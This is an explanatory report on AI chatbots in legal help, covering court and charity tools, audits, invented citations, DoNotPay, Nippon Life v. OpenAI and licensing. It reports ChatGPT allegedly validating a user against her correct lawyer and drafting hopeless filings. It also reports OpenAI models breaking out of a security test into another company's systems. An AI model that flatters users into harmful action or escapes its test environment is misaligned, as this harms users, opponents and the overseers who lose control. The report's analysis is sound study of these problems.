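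Procedure can be a serious obstacle even when nobody disputes the result. *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in Philadelphia in which low-income people who wanted a divorce got either help finding a volunteer lawyer or a referral to self-help resources. Those who got help finding a lawyer were far more likely to end their marriages within 18 months. An uncontested divorce is mostly paperwork, so a good chatbot might replace much of the lawyer's work. Unlike a leaflet or an afternoon workshop, it can answer questions for months.

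The trials found that the benefit of having a lawyer varies. Lawyers seem to help most when the opponent has one and the client has to negotiate or argue, and least when the judge asks the questions. A chatbot is therefore more likely to be an adequate substitute in a benefits appeal than in an eviction case.

### Invented citations

AI-written court papers are most notorious for sometimes citing cases that do not exist. An LLM has learned what citations look like, so it can produce a convincing case name, court and page number without looking up a case. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about these invented citations. By late 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Bloomberg Government reports that a database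 of rulings on improper AI use recorded 52 in February 2026, compared with two in February 2025.

These counts do not give an error rate. Courts miss some invented cases and do not write decisions about all the others, and nobody knows how many filings with AI text contain no invented cases.

Having a lawyer doesn't guarantee that a filing will be free of AI errors, since lawyers are responsible for a large share of the known cases. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four prosecutions. Those errors were arguably worse than most because a defendant's liberty was at stake.

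Lawyers can be expected to catch invented cases, because they have commercial databases that show within seconds whether a case exists, and they can lose their licences if they repeatedly fail to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes self-represented litigants as the least equipped to detect invented cases, since they lack those databases and often don't know that AI can make cases up. They can look up many cases free online, but they have more trouble telling whether a real case supports their argument. *From Process to Evidence* found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI's legal writing.

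Courts do not necessarily excuse self-represented litigants for AI errors in their filings. In New York, anyone who signs a court paper vouches for it, and where a judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, a self-represented litigant has the same duty to check it as a lawyer. At least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had received fines or other monetary sanctions by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Someone with a valid claim would have avoided such a penalty by getting no advice at all.

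### The costs to others and the value of new claims

More lawsuits mean more work for judges, and Congress has added few judges since 1990. Shah and Levy counted entries in court dockets, which list each case's filings, orders and hearings. The average number of entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3 by mid-2025. Because the number of cases also grew, the total for each court rose 158%. Cases did not take longer to finish, so the courts seem to have kept up so far.

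Lawyers contributed to the extra work. Entries in represented cases rose by 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Lawyers can increase the number of lawsuits even without AI. *High-Volume Plaintiff-Side Counsel and Single-Appearance Eviction Cases in Philadelphia* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) found that landlords filed about 2–5% more cases a month after they switched to high-volume eviction lawyers, but their results did not consistently improve.

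These lawsuits also cost the people and companies being sued. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage companies say they now face many suits with invented citations and long-discredited arguments. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a plaintiff who loses usually doesn't owe the defendant's legal fees. Suppose a plaintiff has a 2% chance of winning $50,000. That chance is worth $1,000, so with a free chatbot to write the complaint, it makes financial sense to pay the $405 federal filing fee. The defendant might then spend $10,000 to get the case dismissed, far more than the suit was worth to the plaintiff. Before chatbots, the work of writing a complaint discouraged many weak suits like this one, but also good ones.

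*Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) starts from the fact that people never pursue most of their legal claims. Some of the new lawsuits are clearly claims that would once have gone unpursued. In Vermont, self-represented federal cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. One online guide advised them to draft the papers with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and pay a lawyer $150 to review them. The facts in these cases are simple, and most of the work is drafting the document. A plaintiff may also get a decision without winning the case, if the lawsuit prompts the agency to act.

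It is less clear that the poorest people are benefiting. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived because of low income fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But the number of plaintiffs grew by more than half, which implies that about 30% more people had waivers. Cohen-Sasson also notes that being heard has some value even to people who lose, though this is harder to weigh against a judge's time.

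Restricting chatbots would stop good claims as well as bad ones, so it seems better to help courts sort them. In an experiment with the Los Angeles County court, reviewers checked debt collectors' requests to win by default against people who had not responded to the lawsuit. With an AI assistant, they were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

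Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in that court, according to the same paper. Someone who doesn't respond can lose without a hearing, even if the debt is not theirs or is too old to collect. A basic answer drafted by a chatbot could prevent that, and few of these defendants would otherwise have a lawyer. But the growth in federal court came from people starting lawsuits, and a chatbot cannot help a defendant who never opens the letter or does not think to ask it.

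## Legal-help chatbots run by courts, charities and companies

Courts and legal aid organisations have begun to offer chatbots, mainly to people who have a legal problem and no lawyer. These tools usually answer a narrower range of questions than ChatGPT, using material lawyers have chosen or checked. That should make them better on local law and on where to find help nearby. Few of the organisations have published test results, and several have decided their tools are not yet safe to offer to the public.

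### General chatbots and school disputes in Georgia

Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes a mother whose son received a ten-day school suspension for fighting. Before she called the charity, which helps families in school disputes, she asked ChatGPT about the suspension. It replied that the school had probably broken federal law by failing to test her son for a learning disability, and drafted a letter threatening legal action. Nothing she had told it supported that accusation. She didn't send the letter, and her son was back at school the week after she called the charity.

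The charity then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four questions based on real conversations with parents and caregivers. The questions were about a long suspension, a foster child's enrolment, special education and a disciplinary hearing. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the 12 answers blind. Out of 40 points, Claude averaged 31.27, Gemini 28.79 and ChatGPT 26.81.

All three chatbots wrote clearly and handled federal education law reasonably well, but they rarely mentioned Georgia statutes or local organisations. One answer missed a state law that sets out exactly how a foster parent could enroll his child. Another correctly cited a foster care bill that Georgia's legislature had passed weeks earlier, so general chatbots can get local law right, but not reliably enough for parents to count on it. Individual raters flagged five of the 12 answers as potentially harmful,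 for instance because a parent who followed the advice might miss a deadline. The attorney's most common comment was that the chatbot should have told the parent to seek legal help, which no model did consistently.

Georgia Appleseed has its own chatbot, Seedmore, which gives families basic information about school problems and helps them apply for support. It does not offer legal advice, according to Appleseed Network's *How Georgia Appleseed Is Using AI to Help Families Find Answers Faster*. The charity drew its test questions from conversations with Seedmore but did not report scores for Seedmore itself. The test shows faults in the general chatbots, on a very small sample, but does not show that Seedmore avoids them.

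### How often chatbots recommend a lawyer

A much larger audit, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots usually do mention lawyers. It tested 23 models in three-turn conversations based on 65 court cases about legal help from people without a licence. The cases covered immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. The models recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, but only 61.5% contained a firm recommendation rather than a suggestion such as "consider having a lawyer review these documents".

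The referral rate ranged from 96.0% for a small Google model to 38.8% for a current OpenAI model. Newer models tended to refer people less often, although that trend could be due to chance. The drop within conversations was clearer, with referrals becoming less common after the first reply in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points.

In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) analysed 972 real chatbot conversations in which people wanted legal guidance. In 31.4% of them, people asked for it after their opening message. Someone who starts with a general question about eviction and then asks what to do about their own landlord may miss the reply most likely to contain a referral.

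### Referral when free help is scarce

Even if a chatbot recommended a lawyer every time, many people would not get one. Georgia Appleseed provides legal services to about 300 families a year, while Georgia's schools suspend or expel more than 130,000 students. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) cites a Legal Services Corporation estimate that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

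A useful referral therefore has to do more than say "contact legal aid". It has to send the client to an organisation that handles that kind of problem, accepts people with the client's income and address, has room for another case, and will respond before the deadline. Steenhuis (2025) points out in *That's So FETCH* that people sent to the wrong place may lose their housing or custody of their children while they wait for the right one. For someone with a week to respond to an eviction lawsuit, a bad referral could be worse than a page of instructions.

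The task is easier when the client can pay. The Oregon State Bar's Lawyer Referral Service offers an AI tool for people who want to hire a lawyer. They describe their problem, answer follow-up questions and get a match in three or four minutes. They can also phone the service. The hardest part is identifying the kind of legal problem, because clients often leave out the fact that determines it.

In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) tested how well FETCH, the software they developed with the Oregon State Bar, finds missing facts. They used an LLM to help write 200 short scenarios, each leaving out one important fact. For example, a person with a painful knee might need a personal injury lawyer, but would need a workers' compensation lawyer if the injury happened while stocking shelves at work. FETCH asked a question that would bring out the missing fact in 138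 of the 200 cases (69%). It then switched to the expected category in 90 of those 138, and the researchers judged that its original choice was still correct in another 26.

FETCH did much worse than its 69% average when the missing fact was domestic violence, asking a suitable question in only two of 20 cases. Guidance for family law staff recommends asking every client about violence, because many will not volunteer it. Adding a standard question about violence would probably solve much of this problem, though Steenhuis and Harvey note that it needs careful wording to avoid distressing people. They did not give the scenarios to human intake workers, so the test cannot show whether people would have done better overall.

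Staff at the bar also raised the case of a woman who wanted to remove her mother's ex-husband from her mother's house. She probably had no right to sue. A human might have told her so, but the researchers were reluctant to let software turn her away, because a wrong rejection could end her search for help.

### Facts that clients leave out

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much clients leave out. Sixteen undergraduates in China, eight studying law and eight with no legal background, took part in a pilot study. Each read the claims and facts of a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as though they were the plaintiff. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the facts that mattered to the dispute, while law students included 86.6% in messages that were only about 10% longer.

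The study was small and partly tested memory. Real clients know their own case far better than someone who has read about it for two minutes, but they may be upset or leave out facts that embarrass them. The gap still suggests that legal training helps people recognise which facts matter.

In a second pilot, Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced LLMs consultations that lacked essential facts. Unprompted, the models flagged the missing information in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In 34.4% to 41.3%, they predicted the verdict anyway.

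The full benchmark covers 432 Chinese civil judgments and tests models instructed to ask questions when they need to. Another LLM plays the client and answers from the case file. The models then predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Incomplete account | After asking questions | All key facts given |
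|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

By asking questions, these models recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the accuracy they had lost because facts were missing. In a separate comparison, Claude's score rose to 0.557 when its questions brought out the disputed facts and fell to 0.386 when they did not. It seems that asking a few irrelevant questions can make a model score lower than asking none. Zhang and colleagues did not test lawyers on the same cases, and a lawyer might not recover all the lost accuracy either.

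Four American attorneys who each reviewed ten chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues made a similar complaint. The personal injury reviewers noticed that chatbots didn't ask people about neurological injuries after a car accident, although clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have asked about the owner's finances, because a delay may mainly give the owner time to sell the house for a better price.

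Asking more questions also creates a risk. An immigration attorney objected to a chatbot that asked about overstayed visas, arrests and past removals from the country. A lawyer needs those answers too, but privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer.

### Chatbots from courts and legal aid

The Nevada courts run one of the few public legal chatbots with a published audit. It is part of their self-help website and works in more than 50 languages, according to Herndon (2025) in *Technology and Justice*. It is meant to direct people without lawyers to reliable information on family law and probate, which deals with the property of someone who has died.

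*Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026), produced for the courts as part of a Duke University law course, rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. About 46% were "helpful and actionable", meaning that they were correct and included a next step, and 1% were harmful, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026). The rest fell in between.

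Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. If people act on every answer and only the top and bottom categories matter, the chatbot is beneficial overall unless a harmful answer does more than 46 times as much harm as a helpful one does good. A wrong answer about which form to use for a name change falls far below that threshold, but one that leads a parent to miss a custody hearing or stay with a violent partner could easily exceed it. The audit recommended that the chatbot get better at recognising high-risk situations and suggest calling 911 or child protective services where appropriate.

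The auditors rated answers but did not track what users did next. Their 1% is not comparable with Georgia Appleseed's five out of 12, because Georgia Appleseed chose difficult questions and counted an answer if any rater flagged it.

The same Duke course had earlier audited LIA, a public chatbot from Legal Aid of North Carolina. LIA answers from documents on the most common problems that the organisation's clients bring. According to the organisation's *LIA Overview* (2025), named staff keep this material up to date. They added disaster relief information within a few days of Hurricane Helene in 2024. This is an advantage over a general chatbot because someone who knows the local rules is responsible for correcting outdated answers.

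Keith Porcaro, who teaches the Duke course, notes that courts and charities present their chatbots as only providing information, but people who approach a legal aid organisation expect more and disclose sensitive details. An organisation that invites such disclosures has to decide who can see them and how to respond if the government demands them.

It is unclear whether these tools give better answers than leading general chatbots. Markovich reports that off-the-shelf products now explain the law surprisingly well in plain language, and that in limited testing their errors were mostly misunderstandings or overgeneralisations. A fair comparison would give both kinds of chatbot the same questions from the public and have local lawyers score the answers blind, which neither the Nevada audit nor the Georgia test did.

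### Tools that are not ready for the public

Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas has moved more slowly with its public AI tool than with those for its staff. *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026) reports that staff began using two internal chatbots in spring 2026. Juris helps attorneys with legal research, and LSLAsks answers employees' questions about office policies. In September the organisation was still preparing NAVI, a public tool meant to help Texans identify their legal problem, understand it in plain language and find services in their county. Lone Star is also installing its own computers to run the AI, partly to protect privacy.

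Giving chatbots to staff first makes sense because an attorney can recognise a bad answer. A committee of the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) observed that the people least able to detect an AI's mistakes are also likely to be the least able to remedy them. It recommended narrow, well-tested tools that refer people to a human for questions the tools can't handle.

*AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes five teams of Stanford students who built tools with three legal aid organisations from January to June 2026. All five had a working prototype within weeks, but none was ready for wide release by summer.

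| Task | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Screen callers to a housing hotline | The tool could reject callers before any person had seen the case | Staff review every doubtful case |
| Draft letters for tenants with disabilities | The tool forgot requests made early in a long conversation | It saves key facts separately |
| Find defects in eviction notices | Simple pattern matching reached only about 20% accuracy | An LLM checks each defect and quotes its evidence |
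| Help tenants reopen eviction cases they lost by default | Tenants could not check the documents | Staff use the tool instead of tenants |
| Find criminal charges that a client can have cleared | An early version gave verdicts without reasons | The tool shows the legal rule behind each verdict |

The forgotten requests are a particularly worrying error. A tenant might ask early on for permission to keep an emotional support animal, and the finished letter would omit that request but still read as fluent and professional. If the tenant trusted the letter, they would send the landlord a request for the wrong thing.

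The team working on lost eviction cases originally intended tenants to use its tool directly. These tenants may be days from a lockout, and the document is sworn under penalty of perjury. In testing, stressed users tended to trust polished text that they could not check. The team concluded that "better than nothing" is a fair standard for measuring a tool's impact but a poor reason to release it unsupervised. This position is stronger than Markovich's, and it seems right for a sworn document. Applied to simple explanations of court procedure, it would probably keep useful help from people who have no other source.

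Another team argued that a tool that is 70% accurate with an attorney checking its work is safer than one that is 95% accurate without that check. This is true only if the attorney catches more than five in six of the tool's errors, which would cut the error rate from 30% to below 5%. An attorney with time and the tool's quoted evidence might catch that many, but a tired volunteer in a courthouse hallway might not.

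The students had six months, and most had never built an AI tool. Those limits partly explain their difficulties, some of which a well-funded organisation might have solved. But the teams also had regular criticism from people who do the work every day, which many developers lack. For example, after a prototype let distressed tenants demand changes within 24 hours, one partner pointed out that a landlord's time to respond is a legal matter.

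### Blind comparisons with lawyers

Blind comparisons of AI and human advice are harder to find in law than in medicine. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five LLMs with a lawyer who had one year of experience. The case concerned a customer who found an insect in her drink at a restaurant. The lawyer had six hours for each of five tasks, including legal advice, and could not use AI. Fifty law students rated the work without knowing that any of it came from a person.

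The raters scored the lawyer's work slightly below that of every LLM for summarising the case and identifying the issues in dispute. They could not reliably tell whether a human had written the legal advice, since 55% thought a human wrote GPT-4's advice and 48% thought a human wrote the lawyer's. However, the LLMs often invented material when doing legal research.

One junior lawyer and one consumer dispute are not enough to establish how AI compares with the profession. Students may also reward clear, thorough writing over sound judgement, and an experienced lawyer might have noticed errors they missed. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better on research. More importantly, the lawyer and the models all received the same carefully prepared prompt, so the test left out getting the facts from a client, which is where the other studies found LLMs weakest.

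Tests of legal research tools have a similar gap. Vals AI (2025) put 200 questions typical of private practice to ChatGPT and three specialised products. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, citing valid sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%. Vals AI gave no separate marks for noticing that a question left something out.

The attorneys in Escher and colleagues' study did consider that, and they were much more critical, finding the advice incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. But they knew they were reading chatbot conversations, and they had no human advice for comparison. A busy lawyer at a free clinic might also forget to ask about neurological injuries.

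### DoNotPay's claim to be a robot lawyer

DoNotPay, an American company that began by helping people contest parking tickets, claimed without this kind of evidence that its service was equivalent to a lawyer's. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and said its customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents very quickly.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, announced a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired attorneys to check the quality of its legal documents and advice. Buyers have trouble judging the quality of legal advice even after they receive it, so a subscriber could hardly have discovered any lack of checks by using the product.

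DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The FTC's final order of early 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

The FTC objected that DoNotPay had no basis for a claim it made, which is easier to prove than harm to a particular customer. The case did not establish how good the documents were. The order binds only DoNotPay, which can keep selling AI-written legal documents as long as it does not make unsupported claims about them.

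## Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the licensing of legal advice

The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned its advertising, whereas *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a later case in federal court in Chicago, concerns the legal help itself. It is one of the first cases to accuse a major AI company of the unauthorised practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without the required licence. The plaintiff, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, was the opponent in an earlier lawsuit of a woman who received legal advice from ChatGPT. The insurer says it spent $300,000 responding to court papers that ChatGPT wrote for her.

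### The settlement and the second opinion

Court records show the settlement and the filings that followed, but no court has tested the allegations about what ChatGPT said. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives a full account of the complaint.

Graciela Dela Torre, who had carpal tunnel syndrome and an elbow condition, worked for a logistics company whose disability insurance came from Nippon. Her benefits stopped in November 2021, and she sued the insurer in December 2022. They settled in January 2024. Dela Torre signed a release giving up any future claims, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

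A year later she began to suspect that the settlement rested on errors or missing documents, and asked her lawyer about reopening the case. He replied that there were no errors and that the release ruled out reopening it. According to the complaint, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly agreed and said the lawyer's messages had "invalidated" her feelings. She fired her lawyers. ChatGPT then allegedly supplied new arguments, including that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and drafted a motion to reopen the case.

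The judge denied the motion on February 13, 2025, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit" (quoted in Curtis-Ives, 2026, *ChatGPT on trial*). The day before, Dela Torre had sued another insurer, and she later added Nippon to that lawsuit with the same claims.

Accounts of the number of filings differ. The complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case. For the new case, Curtis-Ives counts 44 motions and other papers, plus 14 requests that the judge accept certain facts without proof. Her total of 74 seems to leave out those 14 requests. Nippon attributes all of these filings to ChatGPT's help. In Forrest and Caravello's *Containment and Counsel*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest cautions that outsiders cannot tell how much ChatGPT recommended and how much Dela Torre decided for herself.

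The complaint also says that one filing cited an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* The Illinois Supreme Court decided an arbitration case of that name in 2011, so the false part may be the rest of the citation or what the filing said the case held.

Dela Torre had a sensible reason to want a second opinion, because legal advice is a credence good and she could not tell whether her lawyer was right or covering up a mistake. But she asked a leading question, as some participants in the Oxford trial did. If the complaint is accurate, the lawyer's reply mentioned the release, so ChatGPT already had the most important fact. Another lawyer would probably have asked to read the release before commenting on the first lawyer's motives.

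### An opponent's three claims

On March 4, 2026, Nippon sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the two organisations behind ChatGPT, but did not sue Dela Torre.

The first claim is tortious interference with a contract, which means deliberately causing someone to break an agreement with somebody else. Nippon says ChatGPT knew about the settlement and encouraged Dela Torre to breach it. But the defendant is OpenAI, so Nippon would have to show that the company, and not just its software, knew about the settlement. Daily Journal's *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice* considers this kind of claim doubtful unless the court finds that OpenAI intended users like Dela Torre to rely on ChatGPT for legal work.

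Nippon's second claim is that OpenAI aided an abuse of process, the use of court procedures for an improper purpose. Nippon points to the volume of filings and alleges that none of the motions had a legitimate aim. Illinois courts interpret this claim narrowly, and a person who files a hopeless lawsuit because she believes in it has not necessarily abused the process.

The third claim is unauthorised practice of law. Illinois's definition of legal practice includes preparing court papers and, in general, all advice to clients on legal matters. By that definition, what ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre looks very much like practising law. Nippon Life adds in its complaint that OpenAI publicised ChatGPT's score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, the test that many US states use to license lawyers, although no state had admitted ChatGPT to practice.

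Illinois has two statutes on who may practise law, and Nippon relied only on the older one, which seems to fit its case less well. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising, while a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services. The court may therefore have to decide whether "person" in the Attorney Act includes a company whose software produced the advice.

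Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, or roughly $4,000 for each of the 74 filings, and $10 million in punitive damages, which is 33 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional, so Nippon would probably receive much less than it has asked for, even if it won on every claim. Nippon also wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from advising Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

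If a lawyer had filed these papers, Nippon would have had a simpler remedy. Federal law lets a judge order a lawyer who needlessly multiplies proceedings to pay the other side's extra costs. The judge can also penalise a self-represented litigant, but someone who sued over lost disability benefits is unlikely to have $300,000. OpenAI was not a party to Dela Torre's cases and signed none of the filings. With this suit, Nippon is partly trying to recover from OpenAI what a court could have ordered a lawyer to pay.

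The simple formula for the value of advice left out this kind of loss because it counted only what happens to the client. Bad legal advice often costs the other side money too, which is one reason lawyers have duties to the court as well as to their clients.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal ...", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company said that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

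The same filing calls ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice", and Kalish accuses the company of wanting it both ways. The two statements aren't quite contradictory, because a law book also helps people without knowing anything. But a law book cannot read a letter from the reader's lawyer and side with the reader against the lawyer. OpenAI has also publicised a bar exam score, which makes it awkward for the company to deny any legal skill.

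Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed the necessary intent through the way it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cited legal scholars who argue that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy. OpenAI answered that persistence isn't enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the outcome.

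Nippon then quoted OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had described the models as "hyperfocused" on their goal. The quotation is embarrassing for OpenAI, which describes ChatGPT in court as a system for predicting words. But the behaviour of newer models in a hacking test is poor evidence of what anyone intended when Dela Torre asked about her lawyer in early 2025.

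The two sides may also dispute what a change to OpenAI's policies means. Curtis-Ives reports that on October 29, 2025, the company barred users from obtaining tailored legal advice, and Zeller, in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, gives the same date. Other accounts date the ban to October 2024. If they are right, Dela Torre ignored a rule already in force, whereas a 2025 ban came after much of the harm. Nippon treats the change as a sign that OpenAI knew about the risk.

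In late July, the request to dismiss was on hold while the court considered a request to reassign the case. The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish wrote about it.

### The argument about product design

Some lawyers think the claim about practising law focuses on the wrong issue. Eran Kahana, who specialises in AI law, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that the court should treat OpenAI as a manufacturer that released a badly designed product, rather than try to decide whether software can practise law.

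Kahana distinguishes between comparing information and reaching a legal conclusion about one person's situation. Telling a car buyer that a warranty resembles those of 13 other dealers is close to comparison, but telling Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong was a legal conclusion. Kahana thinks OpenAI could foresee that people with active disputes would ask for such conclusions, especially after the bar exam publicity, and could have built ChatGPT to refuse to give them. Under product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented a foreseeable harm, and a disclaimer would not cure the defect.

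A ruling about safeguards would set a standard that developers could meet in advance, whereas liability for each wrong answer would make every conversation a potential lawsuit. Kahana proposes three safeguards: built-in refusals, records for checking how the system reached an answer, and a clear statement of what information the system lacks about the court and the stage of the case. An outside body would certify systems that have them.

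Kahana's account has two weaknesses. In US law, product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property, and Illinois courts generally do not let plaintiffs use it to recover purely financial losses such as legal fees. He also suggests that Nippon's first two claims require only that the harm was foreseeable, but interference with a contract normally requires that the defendant knew of the contract and intended to cause a breach.

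The proposed refusals would also block good advice. A chatbot barred from reaching conclusions about a user's own case could not have told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right, and it could not tell a tenant that the deadline on her eviction papers is Friday. A narrower safeguard would fit the alleged facts better. When a user describes a signed release or a final judgment, the chatbot could explain what such documents usually mean, ask to see the wording, and recommend consulting another lawyer before the user fires their current one.

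### What licensing rules protect and whom they exclude

All US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers. In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) writes that these rules exist to protect the public from incompetent advice and the integrity of the courts.

The rules have not always been so strict. Kalish notes that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. In Illinois, however, the Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent in *Robb v. Smith* (1841), saying that the law protected clients against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, companies began to do legal work outside the courtroom and lawyers faced stronger competition, so the rules have also protected lawyers' incomes.

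Licensing rules bar almost everyone except lawyers and people acting for themselves from practising law. Kalish thinks that if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same advice and drafted the same motions, the case against the friend would have been easy to win. The rules can also stop a social worker from telling a client how to answer a lawsuit, even if the advice is correct and free.

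A New York case shows how licensing rules can keep people from getting legal help. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers to help people fill in a one-page form responding to debt collection lawsuits. The state's rules forbid anyone who isn't a lawyer from giving such personal advice. A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing them against Upsolve in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and sent the case back under a less demanding test. Most people sued for a debt never respond, so many lose by default without a volunteer's help.

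Advocates of change apply the same argument to AI. The National Center for State Courts says that differences between states' rules are a significant barrier to AI tools for everyday legal problems, and it proposes, among other changes, permitting vetted tools. *UPL in the age of AI* (Markovich, 2026) quotes Damien Riehl, a lawyer, who asks why regulators would prosecute small legal-technology companies while the largest chatbots answer legal questions every day. Pursuing only the small companies would discourage the tools most likely to have been checked by a local lawyer. Markovich also describes earlier rounds of the same conflict over self-help books and LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents.

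The opposing argument is that a licence brings duties that protect people when the advice is bad. Pierga cites *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), in which a woman described her husband's medical injury to a lawyer, who told her he did not think they had a case. He didn't mention the two-year deadline for suing. She believed him and lost the chance to claim. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that one conversation was enough to make him responsible, because she had sought legal advice and reasonably relied on it.

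A chatbot could easily make the same mistake, and the user might have no one to hold responsible. A lawyer also has a duty to the court, so one who thought Dela Torre's motion was hopeless would have had to refuse to sign it, as her own lawyer in effect did. ChatGPT faced no penalty for drafting it, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed it to keep users engaged.

Dela Torre's case is a poor example of why people need cheaper legal help, since she had a lawyer and he was right. But the injunction Nippon wants would also affect people who have no lawyer. If Illinois's definition covers all legal advice, an order to stop practising law in the state could prevent ChatGPT from explaining an eviction notice. That seems an excessive way to prevent lawsuits like hers, particularly as judges can already dismiss them and restrict people who keep filing.

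Legislators have also moved away from broad bans on advice. A May 2026 amendment narrowed New York's Senate Bill S7263 to chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Forrest and Caravello report that only the state attorney general could enforce the amended version, so the bill would no longer let injured users sue.

### Garfield.Law, an AI firm with a law firm's duties

In England, by contrast, anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may do certain kinds of work, such as conducting a case in court. ChatGPT therefore needs no licence to explain English law. A company needs authorisation to run court claims for clients, and in 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised a firm that does this mainly through AI.

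The firm, Garfield.Law, helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software reads the invoice or contract, writes to the debtor, and prepares the papers for the small claims court, up to trial. When it launched, a first reminder letter cost £2, which made it worth pursuing debts that no ordinary solicitor could afford to chase.

When the SRA announced the approval, it said that the system must get the client's approval before each step and may not suggest case law, because LLMs are prone to inventing it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The founders said that they would check every output at first and only samples later. Checks on Doctronic's renewals in Utah are meant to change in a similar way, but Garfield.Law's solicitors have full professional responsibility from the start.

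Its insurance is also easier to assess than Doctronic's. Every firm that the SRA authorises must have professional indemnity insurance on standard minimum terms, and a limited company needs cover of at least £3 million for each claim. The terms restrict what insurers can exclude, so a client should not lose protection because software made the mistake. The debts are at most £10,000, so a claim would hardly ever approach £3 million. Individuals and very small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman, a free service that can order a firm to pay compensation.

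These duties protect opponents to some extent. Solicitors may put forward only arguments that are properly arguable, and must not waste the court's time. A court can order them to pay costs caused by their improper or negligent conduct. A business that received dozens of hopeless filings from Garfield.Law could therefore seek its costs from the firm as well as from the client.

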